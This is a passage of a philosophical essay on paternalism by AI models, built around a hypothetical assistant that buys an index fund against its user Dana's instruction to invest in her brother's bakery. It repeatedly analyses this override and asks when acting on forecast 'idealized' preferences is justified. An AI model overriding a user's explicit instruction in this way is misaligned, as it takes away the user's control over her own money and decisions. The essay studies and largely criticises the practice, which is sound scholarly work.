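The liberty view faces the same difficulty. Berlin noted that people can manipulate the idea of freedom from interference in the same way, by claiming that only the real self must be left alone. The assistant could then say that it had left the real Dana perfectly free. In Berlin's words, "freedom can be made to mean whatever the manipulator wishes" if he can redefine the person.

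### Whether there is a rational chooser underneath

Many behavioral economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to recover the preferences behind them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this approach pictures each person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that economists have no good reason to think such an agent exists.

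Some choices are clearly mistakes. If several companies sell the same electricity and a household picks an expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, we can assume it would rather have paid less. With many other inconsistencies, it is less clear what the person would prefer. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others first received the mug and then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. Receiving the mug first hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

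We might try to find out what people really prefer by asking what they would choose if they reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, intelligence and self-control. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better overall. If it doesn't, he makes no error by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. He could invent a ranking to be consistent, but it would hardly be a preference Joe had held all along.

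A defender can reply that correcting preferences requires no hidden agent, only the principle that Joe's preferences should be consistent. That is a fair reply to the psychological objection, but the principle doesn't determine whether Joe should consistently choose the cake or the fruit.

The same difficulty affects a method that Infante and colleagues discuss for professionals who decide on a client's behalf. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed that the professional fit a model to the client's inconsistent answers, estimating how much more she minds losses than she values gains and how she weights probabilities. The professional would then reset both to the values that standard decision theory treats as unbiased, and use the corrected model to choose.

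Suppose Dana gives losses twice the weight of gains. She turns down a coin toss that would win her £150 or lose her £100, because to her the loss counts as £200. The corrected model gives gains and losses equal weight, so using it means accepting the bet for her. Her dislike of losing may be a bias, or it may be how she feels about money. The economists can't tell which from her answers, so they decide it when they choose a theory.

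How much this matters for the bakery depends on why Dana chose it. If she mistakenly thinks it is profitable, her choice resembles the expensive tariff. If she is torn between helping her brother and earning a better return, there may be no settled preference for the assistant to discover.

### Grill's middle position

Sugden concludes that public policy should respect people's choices whether or not they reveal coherent preferences. He thinks most people identify with the self that acts and buys, not with one that plans and reflects. Grill replies that only a reflective self could decide which self to identify with, and that it would have no reason always to side with choices it knows to be mistaken. Grill proposes instead that we owe some respect to both choices and actual preferences, and that informed and coherent preferences deserve more respect than other preferences.

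He defends each part with cases where little else is at stake. Suppose I pick one of two identical hummus wraps, and you take it from my hand and give me the other. You frustrate no preference of mine about lunch, but you fail to respect my choice. Or suppose you are lending a jacket to someone who always prefers fashionable jackets to practical ones, even on hikes, and who thinks the decision is yours. She makes no choice, and the practical jacket would be better for her, but you have some reason to lend her the fashionable one.

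Grill identifies a person's informed preferences by starting with the preferences they have and keeping a set that could all be satisfied together, given the facts. Oedipus preferred Jocasta to any other woman, and any other woman to his mother. Since Jocasta was his mother, one of these preferences must be removed. Grill removes whichever involves the least loss, counting how many preferences are removed and how much the person would sacrifice for each. He doesn't imagine a fully informed person, because he thinks the extent of the idealization matters. There is no limit to the facts one might learn, and learning enough of them could produce someone very different.

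To apply this to Variant B, suppose that Dana would give up £4,000 to save the bakery from closing and £1,500 to have her instructions followed. Keeping her savings for a house deposit matters to her as much as £3,000. The assistant has good evidence that the bakery will close anyway and that she will lose her investment.

Her choice is the bakery, and her actual preferences also favor it, by £5,500 to £3,000. But nothing can satisfy her wish to save the bakery, so that wish isn't among her informed preferences. The remaining preferences are for the deposit, at £3,000, and for having her instructions followed, at £1,500, so her informed preferences favor the fund.

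So on Grill's account, the assistant has a reason to buy the fund. The situation resembles his case of a man who crosses a dangerous bridge to save his family, although he can't save them. Grill thinks it would be callous not to stop him. But he gives no formula for weighing informed preferences against choices and actual preferences, and he doubts that a principled one exists.

The strongest objection to B is that the assistant could have avoided the conflict. Grill thinks that overriding a choice is morally bad in one respect even when it is justified, but that falling short of perfect respect is not a moral failing when it is unavoidable. In Mill's bridge example there is no time to talk, but the assistant can reach Dana by phone. If it tells her that the bakery will close anyway, she may choose the fund herself, and then her choice will match her preferences. If she still wants the stake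 because she would rather share her brother's loss than refuse him, buying it can satisfy that preference, which changes the calculation.

Grill wouldn't always defer to someone who has been warned. He thinks a warned bridge crosser's actual preferences would still almost certainly favor turning him back. But that man risks losing his life and everything that depends on it, whereas Dana risks losing £10,000. If the assistant predicts only that long reflection would give her a new taste for index funds, that taste is like the vegetarian's preference for the cheese roll, and Grill's account gives it no weight.

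### Whose standards the forecast follows

Even Grill's limited correction depends on what the person applying it believes. Many Jehovah's Witnesses refuse transfusions partly because they hope to live forever on a restored earth. Grill thinks nothing can satisfy that hope, so he excludes it from their informed preferences and concludes that there is some reason to give them blood against their choice. A doctor who shared their faith would apply the same test and get a different answer.

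Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, recognizes a similar dependence in AI advisers designed around one user's values. Even an adviser that took in only what its user told it would need assumptions about logic, evidence and how people's values change. Lang also admits that it would be hard to verify that such an adviser wasn't secretly serving someone else's values.

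Matthieu Queloz worries about an adviser that, when a user disowns a value, tells her she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions. Lang replies that such evidence *should* be hard to resist, just as it would be if it came from 30 close friends or from her own journals. This is right but incomplete, because 132 cautious investments may be weak evidence of what Dana wants the first time her brother asks for help, and a long record alone isn't enough to tell a passing mood from a change of mind.

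Better evidence would come from tests in which Dana's standards and the assistant's give different results. A developer could run the forecast for someone who has often lent money to relatives and never regretted it. If the forecast still favors the fund, it may reflect a theory of good investing rather than the client's own standards. The developer could also change the model's assumptions, such as the correction for disliking losses. If that alone reverses the forecast, the original result came from the assumptions.

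The most direct test is to record the forecast, give Dana the accounts and time to think, and see what she decides. The test would need to cover many decisions, including some where she is likely to reject ordinary financial advice. If a rule of always buying the fund would have predicted her decisions equally well, the assistant's success is little evidence that it understands her.

Dana's later approval is weaker evidence. The students who received a mug valued it more than those who were only choosing, and she may likewise come to value the fund because she owns it. She might have been just as content with the bakery stake.

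## Does acting on idealized preferences imply a low view of competence?

The assistant's forecast that Dana would choose the fund on reflection may or may not be a criticism of her. Because the assistant acts for her good, Variant B is paternalistic by Quong's definition if and only if it bought the fund because it doubted her ability to decide well once she had the relevant information.

### The argument that it does

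The argument for a low view runs like this:

1. The assistant departs from Dana's instruction because it predicts that she would choose differently under better conditions.
2. Better conditions are those in which people choose better by their own standards.
3. So the assistant treats her actual choice as worse, by her own standards, than another option she had.
4. Choosing the worse option by one's own standards is an error.
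5. So the assistant acts on a negative judgment about her ability to decide.

One objection is that Dana can't be wrong about her own good, because her aims determine what it is. Kious (2016), in *Respect for autonomy*, calls this view the "agent-constitution of the good". It implies that if an autonomous person with diabetes decides against insulin, taking it isn't in her best interest. Kious rejects the view and argues that autonomous people can be mistaken about their good even when it seems to depend only on their aims. This argument supports step 4, because the assistant can then find a mistake without relying on its own values. But it makes step 5 harder to accept, because the people Kious describes are autonomous despite their mistakes.

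Step 2 also assumes that the instruction expressed what Dana wanted, but people often express themselves badly. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment that compared written prompts with past choices as ways of conveying preferences to an AI agent. About half the subjects did better with choices, a quarter did better with prompts, and the rest did equally well with either. Departing from a clumsy prompt may therefore imply a low view only of the user's skill at writing prompts. This has little bearing on Dana's case, though, because an instruction to put £10,000 into her brother's bakery is hard to misread.

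### Ignorance, error and incapacity

Suppose the bakery's accounts show that it is nearly insolvent. If Dana hasn't seen them, she is ignorant of something important. If she has seen them but mistook last year's figures for this year's, she has made an error. If she understands them but has never been able to refuse her brother, though she wishes she could, she lacks an ability, at least with him.

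In all three cases, the forecast could be that an idealized Dana would choose the fund. So we can't tell from the forecast alone what the assistant thinks is wrong with her choice.

Quong's definition covers acting for someone because she seems incapable, but not because she lacks information. Errors are harder to classify. If the assistant expects Dana to admit she used the wrong column as soon as it points this out, it thinks no worse of her than a secretary thinks of an employer who writes the wrong date. If it expects her to insist that the column makes no difference, it doubts her ability to handle the matter. Quong's clause mentions only information, but lack of time doesn't necessarily imply incapacity either. Someone who hasn't had a free evening to think about an investment may still be good at thinking about investments.

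A defender of the assistant can add that everyone falls short of an idealized self. Begon makes the related point that we are all incompetent some of the time by the philosopher Joel Feinberg's conditions for voluntary choice, which exclude ignorance, emotional disturbance, mistaken reasoning and carelessness. Full information and unlimited reflection are an even higher standard. Dana's brother and the assistant's developers don't meet it either, so saying that Dana falls short doesn't rank her below anyone.

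The point that everyone is fallible answers the complaint that the assistant places Dana below other people, but Quong's argument doesn't depend on that comparison. A doctor who lies to every patient because he thinks nobody can cope with bad news treats them all alike but still has a low opinion of each. Universal fallibility also can't explain why the assistant overrode this particular instruction, since Dana was just as fallible when she told it to pay the gas bill, and it did.

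### Could the assistant have told her?

Koenig's master's thesis, *Exploring Ways to Justify Paternalism* (2012), describes a mother who screens her son John's phone calls while he is supposed to be studying, so that his friends can't tempt him to go out. A secretary might also hold calls for an employer who is finishing a report. The two differ in why they don't just pass on the messages. The secretary can say that the calls aren't worth the interruption, while John's mother would have to admit that she expects him to go out if he got them.

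We can ask the same question about the assistant. If Dana lacks only information, the assistant can supply it, and it predicts that she will then choose the fund. She would get the same investment by her own choice. So if the assistant could have told her but bought the fund without doing so, something other than her lack of information must explain the purchase. It may have doubted that she would respond well to the information, which is the judgment Quong describes. Or it may have thought that telling her would take too much time or effort, which needn't reflect badly on her.

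In a version of Variant B where Dana hasn't read the accounts, the assistant buys the fund and messages her immediately afterwards. Messaging her beforehand would have taken no more of her attention, so avoiding an interruption can't explain why the assistant bought first.

Buying the fund first makes little difference if she would have chosen it anyway, or if she would have chosen the bakery and now reverses the purchase. It matters mainly if she would have chosen the bakery after seeing the accounts but keeps the fund because she already owns it. An assistant that buys first to get this result is relying on her inertia to prevent a choice she would have made with full information. It therefore makes a negative judgment about her in Quong's sense, even though the only problem at the start was an unread document.

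Urgency could be a better excuse. Suppose Dana is on a long flight, and the bakery's share offer closes before she lands. The assistant can't reach her, like Mill's passer-by, who has no time to warn the man about the bridge. But the passer-by only stops the man and doesn't choose another destination for him. The assistant could likewise hold the order and leave the money in her account. The fund will still be on sale tomorrow, so the deadline doesn't explain why the assistant bought it, though it may explain why the assistant didn't buy the bakery stake.

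Now suppose that Dana has read the accounts, heard the assistant's warning and repeated her instruction, so the assistant has nothing left to tell her. If it buys the fund anyway, it must think that she has weighed the facts badly or can't say no to her brother, and the purchase is paternalistic on Quong's definition. This is still true if the assistant also knows how often similar customers regretted similar investments, because it could have told her that too.

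In Variant C, where Dana has given no instruction, whether acting for her implies a low view of her competence depends more on the size of the decision. Suppose she has £40 left at the end of the month, and the assistant expects the fund to earn her £2 more than cash over the next year. Asking her would take more of her attention than £2 is worth, especially if such questions came up every week. Buying the fund without asking implies only that her attention is better used elsewhere.

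With £10,000, a message is cheap compared with what is at stake. Suppose the assistant can reach Dana and is choosing between buying the fund outright and first asking whether she prefers it to the bakery. It estimates that:

- the fund would leave her £1,000 better off than the bakery;
- answering a message would cost her £5 in time and attention;
- there is a 90 percent chance that she would choose the fund after hearing everything the assistant knows.

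Relative to the bakery, buying outright is worth £1,000 and asking first is worth £895 (0.9 × £1,000 − £5). Interrupting her accounts for only £5 of the £105 difference. The other £100 comes from the one-in-ten chance that she would hear everything and still choose the bakery.

But counting that £100 as a loss assumes that Dana would be wrong. If the assistant treated her informed answer as better evidence of her preferences than its own forecast, it would conclude that its forecast was mistaken in those cases. Asking would then be well worth £5, because it would stop the assistant buying the wrong thing. So only an assistant that would distrust her informed answer has a substantial reason not to ask.

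The assistant has two motives for not asking Dana, to avoid bothering her and to avoid a bad answer. According to Koenig, Quong remarks that a policy with several motives can still be paternalistic to some extent. On these numbers, the paternalistic motive accounts for most of the decision. But if Dana had told the assistant to invest large sums without consulting her, that instruction would explain why it didn't ask.

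Telling someone before acting doesn't prove respect. Cholbi thinks sincerely offering reasons shows at least minimal confidence in a person and gives her a chance to demonstrate her competence. But he notes that people may offer reasons merely because persuasion is convenient. An assistant might warn Dana first only because customers complain less when it does, and still override her if she disagrees.

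There is a case for telling her first even if overriding her could be justified. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* sets out four conditions for justified paternalistic nudges. The person must face a substantial and preventable harm or loss, the interference must be very likely to prevent it, the benefits must outweigh the risks, and there must be no less restrictive method that would work. Variant B may not meet the last condition, because the assistant hasn't found out whether a warning would be enough.

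### Whether software can have a paternalistic motive

Quong's definition requires a judgment that motivates an act, and it is unclear whether software makes judgments or has motives. The liberty view's benevolence condition raises the same problem. Hofmann (2026), in *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism*, writes that AI systems "enact" paternalism, which leaves open whether they have motives.

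*Moral zombies* argues that algorithms aren't moral agents. If that's right, we shouldn't blame the assistant for what it does to Dana. But the purchase could still be paternalistic, since we can call an act paternalistic without blaming whatever performed it.

One option is to look for the motive in the developers. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* criticizes proposals to let a selected group decide which norms a robot will uphold, because the robot may then enforce what that group thinks is good for everyone else. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* raises the concern that medical AI will follow its programmers' values instead of the patient's. Its example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, not by quality of life.

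This works well when the developers made a deliberate choice. Suppose they found that customers often ignored warnings about investing in relatives' businesses, so they removed the warning and had the assistant buy something safer. They had never heard of Dana, but they acted on a low estimate of customers like her, much as legislators might. It works less well if they only trained the assistant to improve customers' long-term satisfaction and it learned to override instructions without anyone intending it, because then perhaps no person made the judgment.

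In *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, Kühler (2021) argues that a sufficiently autonomous app can itself be paternalistic. An app has no intentions or concept of a good life, but it can pursue a goal and behave *as if* it had a view of what is good for its user. Kühler thinks this is enough for paternalism, with small changes to Dworkin's definition. If an insurance company makes patients use the app, the company may be paternalistic too. Kühler compares this to parents who tell an older child to look after a younger one. The parents are responsible for the arrangement, but the older child still does some of the interfering.

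Kühler's argument concerns Dworkin's conditions, so it doesn't show that an app can have a low estimate of someone's ability. But we can extend it by asking what role a prediction plays in the system. The assistant behaves as if it had Quong's motive when its reason for not telling Dana before it acts is a prediction that she would respond badly. In the £10,000 example, the 90 percent estimate plays this role. If a developer raised it to 100 percent and changed nothing else, the £5 cost of a message would be the only remaining reason not to ask her.

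Many systems have no single number that a developer can change. There, the developer could test the assistant on two customers with the same savings, the same instruction and the same unread accounts. One customer's records show someone who usually changes her mind when she sees good evidence, and the other's show someone who usually doesn't. If the assistant warns the first and overrides the second, it is responding to an estimate of their ability. This wouldn't show contempt, but Quong's definition doesn't require it.

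Some systems even write such estimates down. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one that observes what people do on their computers and infers their motivations, including some they may not have noticed. One example is a student who wants to learn but has so many commitments that she uses AI for her coursework. An assistant with this information can protect study time in her calendar. In a test with 12 participants, an agent that used these inferences proposed actions that met their underlying needs better and were just as useful in the short term.

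An inference that someone neglects what she cares about is close to the kind of judgment Quong has in mind, and here it guides the agent's actions. Such an inference may also be wrong. In a separate evaluation on a scale from −3 to 3, the system's inferences scored much higher for depth than those of an existing method (1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30 against 1.72). This risk of error is a good reason for the agent to propose an action before taking it, as it did in the test.

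One could instead ignore the assistant's inner workings and consider what the purchase expresses, as Cornell does. Cholbi also distinguishes the mistrust an act shows from the mistrust the actor feels, and bases the degree of wrongness on the mistrust the act shows. But what an act shows often depends on its cause. If the assistant bought the fund because it confused two account numbers, Dana could complain that it was unreliable, but she would be wrong to feel patronized.

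Cholbi's comparison of paternalism with cruelty, which can also be unintentional, doesn't alone show that software can be paternalistic. Cholbi thinks paternalists have certain attitudes but need not know it, so a father can be paternalistic without ever noticing that he distrusts his daughter's judgment. This view doesn't obviously extend to something with no attitudes, just as a hailstorm isn't unintentionally cruel. Unlike a hailstorm, the assistant represents how Dana is likely to choose and acts on that representation, so the argument still depends on the role of the prediction.

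The assistant also doesn't have to act on every low estimate it forms. Cholbi draws on the philosopher Ian Carter's idea of "opacity respect," which means not letting people's varying abilities affect how we treat them, as long as they meet a minimum standard. We often can't help noticing these differences, but we can refuse to count them as reasons for treating people differently. An assistant that manages Dana's money will inevitably learn a lot about her weaknesses, but its developers could prevent that knowledge from affecting whether it follows her instructions, unless there is evidence that she is no longer competent.

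### Where Shiffrin and Quong disagree

Shiffrin's and Quong's definitions give different results when the assistant has a better basis for deciding than Dana but doesn't doubt her competence. For example, the assistant might hold the bakery order during her flight because she hasn't seen the accounts. Read literally, Shiffrin's definition makes this paternalistic, but Quong's doesn't if the assistant would follow whatever she decided after reading the accounts.

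Quong's account can also classify an act as paternalistic when Shiffrin's doesn't. Suppose that in Variant A Dana has already seen the accounts, and the assistant sends her three reminders before buying the stake because it doubts that she can stand up to her brother. The decision remains hers, so the reminders aren't paternalistic on Shiffrin's account, unless they amount to the kind of intrusive persuasion that Tsai describes. On Quong's account they are paternalistic, because the assistant is trying to help her and acts on a low estimate of her willpower.

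In Variant D, Quong's definition may not capture Groll's complaint at all. The assistant changes its forecast in response to Dana's request because it thinks she probably knows something it doesn't. That is a fairly high opinion of her judgment, but she still doesn't have the final say.

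## Correcting means and correcting ends

Means paternalism corrects how people pursue the ends they already have, while ends paternalism corrects the ends themselves. If Dana wants the best return on her £10,000 and has picked a poor investment, the fund gets her more of what she wants. If she wants to help her brother, the fund doesn't serve that aim, and the assistant has replaced it with another.

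In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin draws nearly the same line between weak and strong paternalists. A weak paternalist would make people wear seat belts if they really prefer safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also make motorcyclists wear helmets when they sincerely prefer the wind in their hair, because the strong paternalist considers that preference mistaken. A weak paternalist may restrain someone who jumps out of a window expecting to float to the ground, but not someone who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. "Weak" refers to what the paternalist corrects, so a weak paternalist can still support compulsion, as with the seat-belt law.

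### Why correcting means seems easier to defend

*Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (Sunstein 2013) compares means paternalism to a GPS, which takes the driver's destination as given. A driver who ignores its directions may well end up somewhere else. A government does much the same as a GPS when it warns car buyers about fuel costs they tend to overlook, because the buyers want to save money and the warning helps them do it.

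Le Grand and New call a policy paternalistic if it is meant to address a failure of someone's judgment and to further that person's own good, as Le Grand (2018) explains in *Future Imperfect*. Psychologists and economists can show that people choose means that defeat their ends, but no experiment can show that a motorcyclist is wrong to value feeling the wind. For this reason, Le Grand and New (2015) argue in *Government paternalism* that evidence of human error can justify correcting means but not ends.

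Le Grand tests this on Jane, an 18-year-old buying cigarettes. If she doesn't know how large the risk is, the government should tell her and let her decide. If she just cares less about the distant future than officials do, that is her preference, and they have no reason to call it wrong. But she may know the risk and still be unable to imagine being 65 and seriously ill. Le Grand and New count limited imagination as a failure of reasoning, along with limited technical ability, willpower and objectivity. Le Grand thinks Jane's limited imagination can justify making the cigarettes harder to buy.

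This would be hard to apply in practice, because Jane would buy the same cigarettes whether she couldn't picture being 65 or could picture it but didn't much care. Le Grand also assumes that her end is to maximize her lifetime well-being, which makes smoking a bad means almost by definition. Acland (2018) objects that the principles Le Grand and New use to defend correcting means also justify correcting some ends. This seems right about imagination, since someone who has no idea what fame is like can misjudge whether to want it, just as Jane can misjudge whether to smoke.

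Correcting means can also do harm. Drivers, for example, seldom care only about reaching their destination. Sunstein imagines a GPS that forces the car along the best route and admits that this isn't entirely attractive, since some drivers like the scenery or feel nostalgic about the longer road.

### Cholbi's three powers

Cholbi divides the will into three powers to explain why correcting ends usually seems worse than correcting means. *Recognition* is the ability to see an end as worth choosing, *discrimination* is the ability to select among the ends one recognizes, and *satisfaction* is the ability to carry out the choice.

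His example is a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult son from drinking. She could interfere with recognition, so that drinking never occurs to him as something worth doing, by taking him only to restaurants that don't serve alcohol, changing the channel when alcohol advertisements come on, and meddling in his friendships. She could interfere with discrimination by exaggerating the dangers of alcohol. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could interfere only with satisfaction by deceiving him about whether a hard-drinking friend has called to invite him to a bar. She deceives him in every version, so if one seems worse than another, the deception alone doesn't explain why.

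Cholbi thinks the censorship is the worst and hiding the phone call the least bad. Controlling which ends the son notices also shapes what he chooses and what counts as carrying it out, so it takes over more of what makes him a distinct person. Hiding the call leaves his decision to stay sober unchanged. The censorship also shows the most mistrust, because his mother won't even risk letting him think about alcohol. When she hides the call, she doubts only that he will stick to his plan.

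It follows that a benefit large enough to justify interfering with recognition would also justify interfering with satisfaction, but not the other way around. Cholbi applies this ranking only to ways of interfering with the same end, so keeping someone from the church of her choice can be worse than manipulating her taste in pasta. Cholbi also limits the ranking to what is wrong with an act as paternalism, so tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about how it tastes.

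On this account, ends paternalism is usually worse because people who want to change someone's ends are more willing to interfere with recognition and discrimination. But they can interfere with satisfaction alone. If the son liked drinking and had no wish to stop, his mother could still hide the phone call for the sake of an end he doesn't have.

In Variant B, where the assistant buys the fund against Dana's instruction, Dana has noticed the bakery, weighed it and chosen it. The assistant interferes only with carrying out her choice. Cholbi judges the mother leniently partly because she shares her son's aim of staying sober. The assistant shares Dana's aim only if Dana wants a good return, so its paternalism may be less mild than it sounds. If the assistant instead hid her brother's email about the bakery, it would interfere with recognition. It would then take over more of the decision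 than in Variant B, even though Dana would have no broken instruction to complain about.

### Objections to the ranking

In *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, Van Oosterum challenges the ranking in two ways. One draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that a person's psychological ties to their self decades later can be weak. If the son becomes an alcoholic, the man with liver failure in fifty years may be almost a different person from the one who started drinking. Stopping the young man then looks a lot like stopping him from harming someone else, which even Mill allows. Interfering with recognition, supposedly the worst kind of paternalism, may therefore not be wrong here.

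This makes a case for keeping the son from drinking, but not for using censorship to do it. If hiding a few phone calls would protect the older man just as well, Cholbi can still say that the mother should hide them, because his ranking compares methods that achieve the same thing.

Van Oosterum's other case avoids this reply. Doctors are going to give a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion that he refuses and doesn't need to survive. They could hypnotize him so that he never thinks of transfusions, which interferes with recognition, or so that he is paralyzed and can't escape, which interferes with satisfaction. The paralysis seems at least as bad. Cholbi could attribute this to the horror of lying there helpless. Van Oosterum expects this objection and suggests replacing the transfusion with something less frightening, such as cutting the patient's fingernail when his religion forbids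 it.

Van Oosterum concludes that how important an end is can matter more than which power someone interferes with. He treats importance as a "modifier", something that strengthens or weakens a reason without being a reason itself. For example, a discount on coffee strengthens a coffee drinker's reason to visit a café but gives no reason to someone who hates coffee. This fits Cholbi's own remark about church and pasta, but it means the ranking is only a rule of thumb. Dana's assistant therefore needs to know how much the bakery matters to her, as well as which stage of her decision the assistant is interfering with.

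### Internal and external paternalism

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Nir Ben-Moshe (2023) doubts that the line between means and ends is the most useful one, and asks instead whose standard makes a person's judgment mistaken. External paternalism uses a standard from outside the person's point of view, as when a doctor gives a Jehovah's Witness blood because society thinks the patient's religion is false. Internal paternalism uses the person's own values, including those of their "true" or "ideal" self.

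Ben-Moshe's main case is Mr. R., who is thrown from a horse and paralyzed from the neck down. A few days later, he is thinking clearly and asks the doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that his family mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse because she thinks Mr. R. isn't himself. She is correcting what he now wants, so this looks like strong paternalism, but she is appealing to values he has long lived by.

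The true self consists of a person's deepest and most stable commitments, and the evidence for it is mostly in the past, like Mr. R.'s conversation with his wife. The ideal self is the person he could become with more imagination or more coherent values, so the evidence for it is mostly a forecast. Ben-Moshe connects this to Shiffrin in a footnote, where both external and internal paternalists substitute other judgments for the patient's actual ones. An external paternalist uses her own or other people's judgments, while an internal one uses those the patient would make under better conditions.

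Mr. R. might have as much reason to resent his ideal self's orders as a stranger's. Ben-Moshe answers that the paternalism is easier to justify if Mr. R. could come to accept that self's authority by deliberating from his current point of view, rather than through a blow to the head or a sudden conversion. A paternalist who believes this should leave him able to deliberate, and must also give up at some point. If Mr. R. has talked it over at length and still wants to die, the doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

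That limit matters because without it, "he could come to agree" would be nearly impossible to refute. It also makes Mr. R.'s case a poor model for Variant B. Disconnecting his ventilator can't be undone, while keeping it running gives him time to think. Dana could have had time to think if the assistant had asked her a question before ordering anything.

### A ladder from Dana to her ideal self

Idealizing a person's preferences can correct their means or their ends, depending on how far the idealizing goes. For example, the assistant might improve its picture of Dana one step at a time and ask at each step what she would choose.

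It starts by correcting a false belief. Dana wants a safe investment and chose the bakery because she thinks it owns its building, which would cover her stake if the business failed. The bakery actually rents it. Like Yudkowsky's Fred, who asked for the box without the diamond, she has picked the wrong means to her end, and the fund serves that end. But if she chose the bakery to help her brother and only happened to be wrong about the building, correcting the mistake gives the assistant no reason to buy the fund.

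Next, the assistant removes an inconsistency. Dana has said that she won't risk her house deposit, and the £10,000 is that deposit. She has to give up one of the two things she wants, but consistency alone doesn't determine which. If she has always put the deposit first, the fund still serves her ends as she ranks them. If she has never ranked them, the assistant would be ranking them for her. Sugden's criticism of the "inner rational agent" applies from this step on. Yudkowsky calls inconsistencies like Dana's "muddle". An extreme case is someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't.

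Idealizing Dana's preferences may also involve giving her vivid knowledge of the outcomes. She already knows that she could lose the money, but she hasn't pictured another five years in a rented flat, or her brother locking up the bakery for the last time. If the assistant makes only the flat vivid, it influences what she cares about as well as informing her. Sunstein similarly accepts that even an accurate fuel-economy label is a modest form of paternalism about ends, because it singles out fuel over acceleration or style. To avoid this, the assistant would have to make everything Dana cares about equally vivid, and it isn't clear what "equally" would mean. The assistant may still be serving her ends, but it has helped to weight them.

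After a year of reflection, Dana's ends themselves may have changed. She might decide that family loyalty has cost her too much, or that she has been cold to her brother. Her decision could depend on whom she talks to and what else happens that year. Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability "spread". Even if the assistant could predict the result, it would be serving the ends Dana will have next year. She shares those ends now only if she wants to defer to her later judgment, as people do when they say they would like to sleep on it. *Some challenges to the new paternalism* lists among the objections to means paternalism that it favors people's future preferences over their current ones.

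Others can plan for a person's change of mind without overriding her. Le Grand adapts an example of Sugden's in which Jane inherits a crate of vintage wine she doesn't want. Someone who expects her tastes to change buys it from her cheaply, stores it for years and sells it back to her at a higher price. Jane agrees to both sales, so she gets what she wants at the time of each.

At the top of the ladder, Dana becomes more the person she wishes she were. Yudkowsky includes this change in what he calls extrapolated volition. His example is Fred, who wants to kill Steve. Fred's stated reason is that Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. If he had outgrown it, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

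This step still depends on something Dana wants now, which is to be different. If she wishes she were less easily pressured, her ideal self might choose the fund, but if she wishes she were more generous, it might choose the bakery. Many people wish for both. And wanting to be different isn't the same as wanting others to treat you as if you already were. A man who wishes he enjoyed running may not want a friend to enter him in a marathon. Killing Steve is different because Fred already believes it is wrong to kill from hatred, whereas Dana may see nothing wrong with investing in the bakery.

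### How far Yudkowsky would let an AI go

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal extrapolates further than any of these steps. It concerns humankind rather than one customer, and it also imagines that people had "grown up farther together", influencing each other as they changed. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes largely agree. People's wishes would also govern the method, because the extrapolation should include only the desires they would want included.

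He builds in caution about distant forecasts. As a prediction becomes less certain or moves further from people's present selves, it should weaken much faster as a reason to bring something about than as a reason to prevent something. If far more advanced future people would probably put a huge value on cheesecake, that may be no reason to fill our lives with it now, but it probably is a reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. When the forecast is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

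By that standard, a forecast from high on the ladder might justify holding Dana's order for a while, but buying the fund would require much stronger evidence. If the assistant is unsure, it can ask Dana, who is a better person to consult than a programmer.

However, Yudkowsky doesn't think that warning people and then obeying them is always enough. He imagines a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous but grants it once Fred angrily insists, and he sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. In Variant A, the assistant warns Dana and then does as she says. Yudkowsky's objection is serious if Variant A is meant as a rule for every AI and every request, but it has much less force in Dana's case, where the worst outcome is that a competent adult loses £10,000 on a bakery.

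### When one aim is a means to another

All of this assumes that we can tell Dana's ends from her means. But she may want the stake in order to keep the bakery open, want to keep it open in order to help her brother, and want to help him because a close family is part of a good life. Every item in the chain except the last is a means to something else.

Sunstein concedes that whether a policy corrects means or ends depends on how generally we describe people's ends. If a smoker's end is for his life to go well, even the most ambitious paternalism corrects only his means. If his end is to smoke this cigarette right now, there may be no such thing as means paternalism. In hard cases, such as procrastination, Sunstein would instead ask whether the policy improves people's welfare over time, taking all their values into account, since he thinks that is what they really care about. But this assigns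 everybody the most general end. The assistant could defend nearly any purchase that way, and it would lose the advantage of correcting only means, which was that the person herself had chosen the end.

The distinction can still be useful. Lawyers manage with a rough division between a client's objectives and the means of pursuing them. Cholbi mentions in passing that some means cause an end and others partly constitute it. If Dana wants a house deposit, the index fund and the bakery are both causal means of getting one, and the assistant can replace one with the other without changing her end. If she wants to stand by her brother, investing in his bakery may be part of standing by him. Then a larger balance in an index fund is no substitute, even if it would let her give him more money later.

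The assistant can also look for evidence of Dana's ends by asking what she would do if her brother found another investor and no longer needed her £10,000. The bakery was a means of making money if she would ask for the next-best return, but not if she would ask whether he could use help with the rent.

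## How lawyers and other agents divide decisions with those they serve

Anyone who acts for other people professionally needs to know which decisions belong to the client. Philosophers have struggled to define a person's sphere of legitimate agency, but courts and professional bodies have had to draw the line, often in cases where the agent honestly thought the client was making a mistake. American law has some of the clearest rules. They might not govern Dana's account, but they apply to people in much the same position as her assistant.

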